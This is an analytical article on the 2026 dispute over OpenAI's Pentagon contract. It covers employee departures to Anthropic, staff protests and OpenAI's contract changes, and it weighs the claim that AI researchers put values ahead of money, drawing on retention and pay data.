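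John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, gave the same reason for leaving when there was no Pentagon deal to react to. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024 because he wanted to "return to hands-on technical work", as Fortune (2025) recounted. He also wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Schwarzer made no similar denial about the Pentagon deal. Perhaps that was deliberate, or perhaps he saw no reason to defend a contract that his new chief executive despised.

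If the timing was pure coincidence, there should be paperwork from before 27 February, such as a signed offer or a notice to Schwarzer's managers, but none has become public. The circumstantial case for coincidence is still fairly good. He took over post-training in March 2025 and left in March 2026, and he mentioned the year himself, which is a natural point to take stock of a job.

The job of leading post-training also changed hands often. Barret Zoph, an earlier head, left in September 2024 on the same day as two other leaders, as Palazzolo and Huang reported in *A Flurry of Leadership Departures at OpenAI; Meta Flexes Its Advantage*. Liam Fedus also led the team before Schwarzer. His promotion caused such upheaval that several researchers asked to switch teams, according to the Ben's Bites newsletter's summary of The Information's reporting.

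Jerry Tworek, the colleague Schwarzer credited first in his post, had left in January because his research plans did not fit OpenAI's priorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* (2026). OpenAI's engineers were leaving for Anthropic well before the dispute, as Nolan described in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic in a one-sided talent war* (2025).

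So many people were leaving OpenAI that it would not have been remarkable for one to leave close to the Pentagon deal by coincidence. In July 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* named five other prominent people who had already left that year. If five departures fall at random over six months, the chance that at least one lands in a given four-day window is about one in ten, and in a given fortnight about one in three. Reporters would probably have linked a departure at any point in that fortnight to the deal. This calculation is crude, and Platformer's list was incomplete, which raises the odds. The chance that the person would go to Anthropic in particular was lower.

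The remaining possibility is that the deal settled a decision he was already close to making. Talks with Anthropic that began before 27 February and ended after it would be evidence for this, as would a leaving date that he brought forward. His remark about having thought "for quite some time" supports the idea that he was already close to a decision, at least about returning to research. Only the date and the phrase about his friends support the idea that the deal settled it.

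This explanation is attractive partly because it would fit almost any departure that spring, including one that the deal had not affected. But it also describes how people often leave jobs, wavering for months and then quitting after a bad week.

The deal alone probably did not cause Schwarzer to leave. Whether it hastened his departure is unclear, and he may be the only person who could say. News coverage has not helped much. The article that used the phrase "mere hours after" also described him as part of a "values-driven migration", a phrase it credited to unnamed industry analysts. exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quoted most of the same post but did not mention the Pentagon.

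His post is better evidence that Anthropic attracted him than that the deal drove him away. He said values were part of the attraction, but not whether they mattered more than his friends or the work. He also didn't mention pay, so it is unclear from the post whether he gave up money to go.

### Since the move

Schwarzer joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff, according to exchange4media. That fits his wish to stop managing, but the title is as uninformative in his case as in Kalinowski's. Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger had the same title at Anthropic in July 2026, when he signed a public statement by AI company employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories.

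Schwarzer's website gives his new title but no project, and he has no known publication from Anthropic. His page on ML Anthology, *Schwarzer, Max*, lists 13 machine learning papers, the latest from 2024. The gap in his publications therefore began while he was at OpenAI, when he was plainly busy, so it is weak evidence about what he is doing now. He said he wanted hands-on research, and he may well be doing it, but outsiders know only his title.

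OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a replacement for Schwarzer. One plausible candidate was Yann Dubois, whom Schwarzer thanked for his work on o1 and o3, but Dubois signed the July statement only as a post-training researcher. Schwarzer seems to have been right that the company could manage without him, since OpenAI kept releasing models and Platformer described "broad enthusiasm" for GPT-5.6 in July.

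## What did the employees who stayed do, and did OpenAI change course?

Far more OpenAI employees protested than resigned. The largest protest was an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", in which Google and OpenAI staff urged their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon permission to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The first signatories signed before there was a Pentagon deal to object to, because they supported Anthropic and hoped their own employers would hold the same position.

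### Who signed the letters?

Nearly 50 people from OpenAI and 175 from Google had signed the open letter in an early count by The Decoder. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on 27 February. A day later it was 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, if the figures in a blog post, mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), are right. The total eventually came close to a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

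OpenAI's share of the names nearly doubled around the time of the deal, while Google's more than tripled, so publicity probably explains much of the growth at both companies, rather than the deal itself. OpenAI staff made up only about one in seven signatories on 28 February.

Other letters were directed at companies besides OpenAI. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, asking that Google apply Anthropic's red lines to its Gemini models, The Decoder reported. Another group of workers called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's advances and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

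### The court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, employees of Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case but want to inform the court. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reported 37 signatories, including Dean. They signed in a personal capacity.

The employees mainly argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" in AI and beyond (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They also argued for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

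One signatory, Irpan (2026), explained his reasons in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. He supported both red lines, and his reason on surveillance was much the same as Anthropic's. He accepted that the Pentagon was entitled to drop a contract it no longer liked, but objected to the supply-chain risk designation, which he called "way too big of an overreach". He had considered the risk to his career and did not expect much harm from signing. He wrote that he generally liked to keep his options open, but saw no point in doing so if he never used them for things he believed in.

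Signing the brief was a milder act for an OpenAI employee than criticising the Pentagon deal. OpenAI also opposed the designation, so employees could support Anthropic in court without contradicting Altman. The brief is good evidence that some staff cared about how the government treated a competitor, but it does not show what they thought of OpenAI's own contract.

### How OpenAI explained the deal

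According to Goldman, Altman told employees at a meeting on the afternoon of 27 February that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. The following night he took questions on X, along with Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, and Boaz Barak, a member of technical staff who works on AI safety. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, wrote that some of the effort seemed intended to calm OpenAI's own employees.

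Altman's main defence was that OpenAI had moved fast to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, which he feared could end with the government coercing or nationalising a laboratory. If that worked, he said, "we will look like geniuses", and if not, people would go on calling OpenAI "rushed and uncareful". It did not work, at least for Anthropic, which Hegseth formally designated three days later. Like Hegseth, Altman was also wary of unelected executives setting the rules, and he feared AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government".

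Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, said that OpenAI had accepted all lawful uses but made the Pentagon name the relevant laws in the contract. When people asked about commercial data, such as phone locations, she conceded, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," but added that the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance.

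Barak thought people at Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because any technology company depends to some extent on how the Pentagon interprets the terms. The point is fair, but it applies equally to OpenAI's contract. If contract wording can do so little to constrain the Pentagon, OpenAI's case has to rest on its technical safeguards.

Mulligan and Barak were the most prominent employees to defend the deal, but both spoke for the company, so their support does not show what most staff believed. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, relayed a further assurance from Mulligan that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most spying and covert action (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*).

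Others at OpenAI criticised the deal under their own names. Leo Gao, who works on keeping AI models aligned with human values, objected that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing", Kahn reported. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to worried employees, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full text because the system is classified.

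### What produced the additions of 2 March?

OpenAI announced its additions to the contract on the night of Monday 2 March. Schwarzer announced his departure on 3 March and Kalinowski on 7 March, so neither announcement can have caused the change. Either of them might have influenced it by privately warning managers that they could resign, but no public evidence suggests that this happened.

OpenAI also faced pressure from outside the company that weekend. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, while critics urged people to switch and covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices in chalk graffiti. The Information, citing TechCrunch, reported a surge in ChatGPT uninstalls. Lawyers and policy experts publicly critiqued the published extracts. OpenAI's employees were complaining at the same time, so we cannot tell their influence apart from that of users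 or outside experts by the dates alone.

OpenAI added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans with purchased data, addressing the gap that people had asked Mulligan about two days earlier. Her answer and the new clause are technically compatible, since the Pentagon can still buy the records. But on Saturday OpenAI had presented purchased data as something it could not control, and by Monday it had a written limit on using its models to exploit that data.

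The assurance about intelligence agencies was less of a change, because Brown had already relayed something similar. But Mulligan now named the agencies and included the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its inclusion mattered because some of its work falls outside Title 50, and it is believed to have bought commercial data on Americans.

OpenAI did not drop the permission for all lawful purposes, which Gao had criticised most directly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement" but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

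OpenAI said the additions were meant to make its principles "as clear as possible". Altman admitted in a memo to staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed", which suggests that criticism played at least some part. Most likely, outside experts identified the gap in the contract, and anger from users and employees gave OpenAI a reason to close it quickly. The Pentagon also had to agree to the additions. It had just thrown out one supplier of classified AI and is unlikely to have wanted to lose a second.

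At a staff meeting the next day, Altman was much less accommodating about how the Pentagon would use the models. He told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions", according to a source quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. They might think a strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." He still expected OpenAI to keep some bargaining power, and hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).

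### What did OpenAI do next?

In July OpenAI published national security principles that apply to its Pentagon work. It said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that it had held listening sessions across the company, involved employees from research, safety and policy teams, and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to give independent judgement. It also promised to follow a set process for deciding which government work to accept and to share lessons from its decisions with staff.

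This is the closest OpenAI has come to answering Kalinowski's complaint about governance. The principles came four months after she resigned, so her departure could have contributed, as could complaints from the employees who stayed. OpenAI has not credited either.

The principles still allow military work. OpenAI ruled out mass domestic surveillance and any use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", but it did not categorically exclude offensive operations or targeting, which would receive "heightened scrutiny". The principles do not require a person to approve every action a system takes, including each lethal strike, as long as people make informed decisions about the types of target, the area, the duration and other limits.

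In September a dispute arose over how often OpenAI's models could refuse Pentagon requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document, released through a freedom of information lawsuit, in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February, three weeks before the Pentagon deal, suggests that OpenAI had accepted that version of the contract. OpenAI said the contract document was an early draft and that it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then hours later said to disregard the confirmation. Without the executed version, we cannot safely conclude that OpenAI agreed to the clause. If it did, the clause would be hard to reconcile with its claim that trained refusals protect its red lines.

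OpenAI has also hired people to work on these questions. Sarah Yager, its human rights lead, at first suspected that her job might be a public-relations stunt but later felt she'd had some early success in making the technology safer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*). She said that what the military could do with AI "keeps me up at night".

On 2 November OpenAI announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would become senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. The company said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national security, particularly among American allies, and help its own teams understand what security institutions need. His appointment suggests that OpenAI wants more national security work. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* that Gwanhoo Lee,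 a professor at American University, saw it as part of a trend of hiring officials to win government business.

OpenAI was building ties to defence before the dispute. It put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, on its board in June 2024 and became a partner of Anduril later that year. Driscoll's hiring therefore does not show that OpenAI turned towards defence after the protests, and it is not evidence either way on whether the red lines have moved. It is not a simple sign of closeness to Hegseth either, since Driscoll left the Pentagon in September after widely reported clashes with him.

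Caroline Zier is OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Broadband Breakfast article promoting an event where she was due to speak. Only the headline puts her in charge of the limits. The article mentions no power to set a limit or block a use. A photo caption places her at a civil liberties nonprofit instead of OpenAI. Zier spent more than 15 years in defence policy, most recently as deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. Her appointment shows that OpenAI wants Pentagon experience in its strategy work, but not that she enforces its limits on military use.

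### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members disappointed by an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). He argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could plausibly leave, but that an organisation may lose its most effective critics if they leave too soon.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), an International Business Times summary of an Axios report, described elite researchers using unusual influence over company policy after an intense contest to recruit them. OpenAI's researchers could leave, and managers would have known before a resignation on 2 March that unhappy researchers had other offers.

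Kalinowski's exit drew wide attention to her complaint about governance and freed her from responsibility for whatever OpenAI agreed to next. But OpenAI responded by restating its red lines and offered no new terms, and she had left before it held its listening sessions. The employees who stayed had a better chance of influencing the contract and the July principles, though they kept working for a company whose deal some of them thought was wrong.

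Staff objections have had more effect elsewhere. In 2018 they helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. When Google employees protested against their company's own Pentagon deal in 2026, they gathered around a thousand signatures but had less influence (Fortune, 2026). One reason was that Google had learned from Maven and shut down its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. OpenAI's critics could use X, where McLaughlin's post drew nearly 500,000 views.

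## What did the Wall Street Journal argue, and does its evidence support it?

Meghan Bobrowsky of The Wall Street Journal linked the two departures to a broader claim about what AI researchers want. Her article came out between 9 March 2026, when Anthropic filed the lawsuit she mentioned, and 11 March, when the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarized it in *Confrontation with the Pentagon intensified competition among leading artificial intelligence developers* (2026). Low (2026) reposted the text on his blog two days later in *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage*.

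### The argument in steps

Bobrowsky made two claims. The narrower one is that the standoff cost Anthropic a customer but brought it "a momentary advantage" in the competition for staff. The broader one is that OpenAI's defections are a reminder that "values have frequently trumped money for the most sought-after prospects". Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. At least two high-level employees resigned from OpenAI after the Pentagon deal, "citing values and principles".
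2. Researchers with competing offers could command packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the money on offer was very large.
3. In the summer of 2025 Meta made such offers to staff at both companies. OpenAI responded with bonuses and Anthropic left its pay structure alone, yet Anthropic lost two people and OpenAI lost "several dozen".
4. Anthropic kept its people because they believed in its mission.
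5. Values have therefore often mattered more than money to the people companies most want to hire.

The fourth step is Amodei's explanation. Bobrowsky quoted it and did not argue for it separately, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

She called the defections a "reminder", which implies that readers already had reason to believe the general claim about what researchers frequently do. Most of the support for that claim therefore has to come from the comparison with the Meta episode. If the comparison is sound, the two departures need only be further examples, but they are far too few to establish the claim without it.

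Her wording was fairly cautious, but some retellings were less so. Low's headline dropped the word "momentary", and Nasha Niva concluded that the episode "showed" that money and technology are not all that matters in the industry. The description of The Wall Street Journal's own podcast, *How the Pentagon Standoff is Shaking Up the Fight for AI Talent*, suggested only that the standoff "may be giving" Anthropic an edge, but it also stated that OpenAI's deal "has resulted in at least two resignations". The article itself had placed Schwarzer's move after the deal and quoted his other reasons for moving.

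Bobrowsky's "frequently" is also a modest claim, because values could frequently win even if money won more often, and there is good evidence that money often did. Fortune (2025) judged that "in many instances, the fat figures worked" when Meta and others made very large offers in 2025, although some researchers turned them down. Testing Bobrowsky's claim properly would require a count of how many people faced a real choice between more money and an employer whose values they preferred, and how they chose, but nobody has published one.

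### What Amodei told the investors

Amodei himself gave the figures for losses to Meta, in a private session at Morgan Stanley's annual technology, media and telecoms conference in San Francisco in the first week of March. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘What will our kids do?’*, described the conference as a gathering of investors and the biggest names in technology. Altman was also a guest. Amodei apparently spoke on Tuesday 3 March, since AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits ‘Mission’ for Staff Retention After Startup Hits $19 Billion* placed his remarks about retention on a Tuesday. Schwarzer announced his move the same day.

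According to Bobrowsky, Amodei recalled telling employees during Meta's campaign that "you're here for the mission" and that the company would hold to its pay system. "If you leave, you leave," he said. He mentioned the two losses to Meta and said Anthropic still had all its co-founders and almost all of its first 20 employees. He called its retention rate "just the best in the industry" and credited "leading from values first".

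Amodei had an obvious interest in this account. An AI company's value depends heavily on a few hundred people who can resign at any time, and investors want to hear that they will stay. Anthropic made the same point in its October filing to sell shares to the public, where it called talent "one of our most important advantages" and described the people it needed as those "who share our mission" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*). Amodei was also in open conflict with OpenAI, whose safeguards he had dismissed as "safety theater" a few days earlier.

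His numbers may still be correct. He would certainly know how many of his own staff had gone to Meta, and a number as low as two could easily embarrass him if it were wrong. His figure of "several dozen" for OpenAI's losses is a competitor's estimate, though probably an informed one, since many of his colleagues used to work there. The article gives no count from Meta or OpenAI to compare with his.

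Outside data partly supports the claim about retention. Fortune (2025) reported retention rates from a 2025 report on tech hiring by SignalFire, a venture capital firm: 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Anthropic ranked first, but it led DeepMind by only two percentage points.

More importantly, the 80% figure predates Meta's summer campaign. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, explained that it refers to people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 and were still there two years later, a period that ended in early 2025. The SignalFire data therefore suggests that Anthropic was already good at keeping people, but it does not show how the company fared once Meta started offering very large pay packages.

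### Two against several dozen

"Several dozen" might mean anything from 24 to about 60. If it means 36 and Anthropic lost two people to Meta, OpenAI lost 18 for each one that Anthropic lost. But OpenAI was the larger company. If it had three times as many employees as Anthropic in mid-2025, the ratio per employee falls to 6 to 1. The table shows how the ratio changes with OpenAI's losses and relative size, keeping Anthropic's losses at two.

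| OpenAI's losses to Meta | Per-head ratio if OpenAI was twice as large | Three times as large | Four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 36 | 9 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 60 | 15 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |

Total headcount isn't quite the right measure either, because Meta wanted researchers and engineers. OpenAI ran a large consumer business in ChatGPT and may have employed a larger share of its staff in other jobs. If so, the gap per researcher was wider than the gap per employee.

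The difference between the two companies was probably not just luck. Suppose that staff at both were equally likely to leave for Meta, that OpenAI was three times as large as Anthropic, and that 38 people left in all. Anthropic would then be expected to lose nine or ten people, and the chance of it losing two or fewer would be about one in 600. Under the assumptions in the table least favourable to Anthropic (24 losses at OpenAI, and OpenAI four times as large), the chance rises to about one in 12. The true chances are higher, because both figures treat each departure as a separate decision, whereas colleagues often follow one another to a new employer.

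The difference is harder to interpret because Meta chose whom to approach. For example, if Meta had made offers to 100 people at OpenAI and 36 had accepted, the acceptance rate would be 36%. If two of 40 people at Anthropic had accepted, the rate there would be only 5%, a striking result for Amodei. But if Meta had approached only six people at Anthropic, the same two acceptances would make the rate 33%, almost the same as at OpenAI.

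The number of people Meta approached at each company is not public. Amodei discussed the point in general terms on an episode of the Big Technology Podcast released on 30 July 2025. Burleigh (2025), in *知名AI公司CEO:我留住员工不靠高薪*, reported him as saying that Anthropic had lost few employees even though competitors had tried to hire them. He said he had talked to many employees who had turned offers down, and that some would not even speak to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. That makes the version with only six approaches unlikely, but "many" could still mean 15 or 150.

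Meta might also have approached Anthropic's staff less often because it expected them to refuse. The low number of approaches would then be a sign of loyalty at Anthropic, not a reason to discount that loyalty. But Meta could equally have focused on OpenAI because it wanted people who had worked on reasoning models or on a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### Was it the mission that kept them?

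Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei as saying that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely "alignment with the mission". That could explain why Anthropic's employees were much more likely to refuse Meta, if they really were. OpenAI spent money to keep its people, while Anthropic, by Amodei's account, made no special effort to do so. This supports his explanation, because if pay had been decisive, OpenAI should have done better at keeping them.

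The two companies' policies differ a little less than they seem to. Fortune listed both Altman and Amodei among the chief executives who had said they would not match poaching offers, so OpenAI's bonuses may have fallen far short of what Meta was offering. Bobrowsky also cited OpenAI's removal of its vesting cliff, the period a new employee must stay before receiving any of the promised equity. OpenAI did that only in December, after the summer's losses. The change makes a job offer more attractive, but it is poorly suited to keeping people because it also lets new employees leave sooner with some of their shares.

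A more serious difficulty is that staying at Anthropic was not an ordinary financial sacrifice. Burleigh gave the company's valuation in August 2025 as $61.5 billion. By February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion, and The Information reported that employees were selling $6 billion of their shares. An employee who refused Meta and kept Anthropic shares would have seen them rise roughly sixfold on paper in about six months, before allowing for any new shares the company issued. No one could be sure of that in the summer of 2025, but employees of a fast-growing company could reasonably expect its shares to rise. Some may have turned Meta down because they thought Anthropic would make them richer, or rich enough that more money no longer mattered much.

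Amodei's remark about the co-founders and first 20 employees is especially weak evidence for this reason. They joined earliest, so they probably hold some of the largest stakes in a company that by October was preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. They also cared enough about Anthropic's purpose to join when it was tiny. They had both financial and moral reasons to stay, so the fact that they stayed doesn't show which mattered more.

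Researchers also weighed things other than values and money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) listed several that top researchers say they care about, including access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A researcher might have turned down Meta because Anthropic had better models, or because a friend ran the team. The word "mission" can cover many of these reasons. Someone who believes Anthropic will develop the most important technology of the century, and wants to be there when it does, is devoted to the mission in one sense, but an ambitious person with no interest in safety might feel the same.

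Amodei's comparison supports the claim that most people at Anthropic who received very large offers from Meta stayed, which is surprising enough to need an explanation. Belief in the company's values is probably part of it. But they may also have stayed because they expected to become wealthy at Anthropic, and the comparison cannot separate the two motives. It therefore does not establish Bobrowsky's claim that "values trumped money."

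### What do the two departures add?

Bobrowsky described the two OpenAI employees as "citing values and principles". Kalinowski wrote that her resignation was about principle, while Schwarzer praised Anthropic's values in a list that also included its talent and research taste. Combining the two words suggests that both left in protest, although the article quoted enough of Schwarzer's post for a careful reader to notice the difference. At almost the same time, Fortune (2026) reported more cautiously that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, and named only Kalinowski.

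The Journal's general claim is that the most sought-after people put values ahead of money, and neither case fits it fully. Kalinowski put her principles ahead of her job, but she was not a researcher. Schwarzer was a researcher, but he had several reasons to move, and Anthropic could pay him very well. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic reportedly paid more than any other AI company, including OpenAI.

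Neither Kalinowski nor Schwarzer is known to have turned down a larger offer. Kalinowski has not said how much equity she forfeited or whether OpenAI tried to keep her, and Schwarzer has not said how his pay changed. Without a known sum that either of them refused, the public record does not establish that they put values ahead of money.

The article also lacks a baseline for ordinary departures. SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 67% for OpenAI provides a rough one. If people leave at a steady rate, about eight in every 1,000 employees go each fortnight. Senior staff may leave at a different rate, but if OpenAI had 100 people at roughly Kalinowski's and Schwarzer's level, slightly fewer than one of them would leave in an average fortnight. Two is more than that, but not by enough to prove anything unusual happened. The reason to connect Kalinowski's departure with the deal is her own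 explanation for leaving.

Bobrowsky did include one case that is awkward for Anthropic. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma left the company in February, partly because it changed a safety policy. His departure fits her claim that values influence where people work, but it fits less well with the idea that Anthropic always benefits.

### Costly words and an older pattern

A defender of the article could reply that public resignations are informative even when there are few of them. Most people who dislike an employer's decision stay or leave quietly. Someone who resigns publicly over a contract risks friendships, future jobs and perhaps unvested shares, so they probably mean it. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is credible because someone who felt less strongly would not bother. For each person who speaks out, there may be several who feel the same and leave without explaining,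 or who turn down a job at OpenAI that they would otherwise have accepted. A recruiting advantage would consist largely of such refusals, which people don't usually post about.

This is a good argument for taking Kalinowski seriously. It is weaker for Schwarzer, because praising a new employer when joining it requires no sacrifice. It also doesn't show how many quiet departures and refusals there were over the Pentagon deal. There may have been many, but the two public cases would look the same if there were hardly any.

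The second reply is that the events of March were the latest in a long series. Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research before he founded Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Bobrowsky wrote that Amodei and his co-founders had felt OpenAI was rushing towards a commercial product without putting safety first. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, revealed that Altman had given the board misleading information about the company's safety standards. Lazzaro (2024) suggested that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. SignalFire found in 2025 that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Meta's failed attempt to recruit from Anthropic followed that summer.

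OpenAI's size also affects the SignalFire ratio. A larger company has more engineers who might leave for Anthropic, but also more vacancies for Anthropic's engineers to fill. If both grow in proportion to the company, the effects roughly cancel out, so size alone probably doesn't explain a ratio of eight to one. However, Anthropic was young and hiring quickly, which would have increased the number of engineers moving there whatever they thought of its values.

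If engineers already preferred Anthropic in 2024 and 2025, then values plausibly mattered to many of them, which supports Bobrowsky's general claim. But that preference cannot have come from the dispute with the Pentagon, which weakens her narrower claim. Schwarzer's move looks like part of the older pattern, since he wrote that people he trusted had been joining Anthropic for a couple of years. Showing that the standoff gave Anthropic an extra advantage would require evidence that people moved at a faster rate after February 2026 than before, which an article written within two weeks of the deal could not have provided.

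"Momentary" may have been apt. In August, Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that Amodei had expressed concern about new staff joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The company had also changed a good deal since it held out against Meta. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported in November that the investor Paul Kedrosky put median employee tenure at Anthropic at about nine months. If he is right, roughly half the staff arrived after mid-February 2026 and never had to choose between Anthropic and the offers Zuckerberg made the previous summer.

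## How much money was at stake for AI researchers?

In 2014 the AI laboratory DeepMind's staff costs were about $345,000 per employee, and around 2023 top software engineers could earn more than $700,000 a year, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. By the summer of 2025 Meta was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Salary, bonuses and equity

AI researchers receive a salary, equity, and often a bonus for joining or staying. Equity is the hardest part to value, and for the most sought-after researchers it is usually the largest. It mainly takes the form of stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually staying long enough.

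When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its staff held options with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, so an option with that average purchase price was worth about $80.

Employees earn equity gradually, a process called vesting. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year cliff, which means that an employee who leaves in the first year gets no equity. A quarter of the grant vests after 12 months, and the rest vests in instalments over the next three years.

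Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Some companies arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported one such plan in February. After a company lists on the stock market, employees can sell to anyone, though often in stages. According to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026), Anthropic let staff other than its founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after it reports its 2026 results.

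An expected payout can disappear before employees receive it. In 2025 the staff of Windsurf, an AI start-up, were expecting a payout from a $3 billion sale to OpenAI when their chief executive left for Google and took several key employees with him. For a weekend the remaining staff thought they had lost the money, but within days a smaller company agreed to buy Windsurf and included everyone in the payout, according to Jacobs in *Silicon Valley's AI boom turns into a battle for brains*. Meta's offers were attractive partly because much of the money was cash or shares that people could readily sell.

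### What did Meta offer?

The best-known figure is the $100 million signing bonus that Altman, whose company competes with Meta, described on his brother's podcast in June 2025. He said Meta was making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with annual pay even higher than the bonus, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He had a reason to make the offers sound enormous, because bigger offers made the people who refused them look more devoted to OpenAI. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was being dishonest and that offers on that scale were only for a few leadership jobs.

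Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "pretty sure it's real", Wccftech reported. But he then described $100 million over a four-year package, a much smaller offer than $100 million for signing.

WIRED reported that Meta had offered packages of up to $300 million over four years. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that people had misrepresented and exaggerated the offers. Jacobs added that Meta would pay a third of the largest packages in the first year. That is about $100 million, so Altman may have had roughly the right amount for the first year but described it incorrectly.

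The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The Wall Street Journal reported that he turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion. Stone called that description inaccurate and said the value of any package depended on Meta's share price. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later on terms that are not public.

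Tulloch would have been the most impressive name on a list of refusals made in August 2025. Amodei's stories about employees who would not speak to Zuckerberg come from the same summer. They are good evidence of what those employees did then, but some may have changed their minds since.

Others accepted Meta's offers sooner, including Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI and Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple. Bloomberg put Pang's package at hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, more than Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive. Apple declined to make a counter-offer. Meta also recruited Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. His move suggests that people who work at a company with a stated mission may still accept offers from elsewhere, though Gross may have had reasons other than pay.

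Altman told his researchers that Meta had failed to get its first choices and "had to go quite far down their list". Even so, OpenAI lost dozens of people to Meta, while Anthropic, by Amodei's count, lost two.

### How did OpenAI and Anthropic respond?

OpenAI gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and offered more stock than its competitors, according to the Journal's reporting. It also ended its vesting cliff in December 2025. A $1.5 million bonus is only 1.5% of $100 million, so OpenAI was not trying to match Meta's best offers. It may have wanted to keep the much larger number of employees whose outside offers were very good but smaller.

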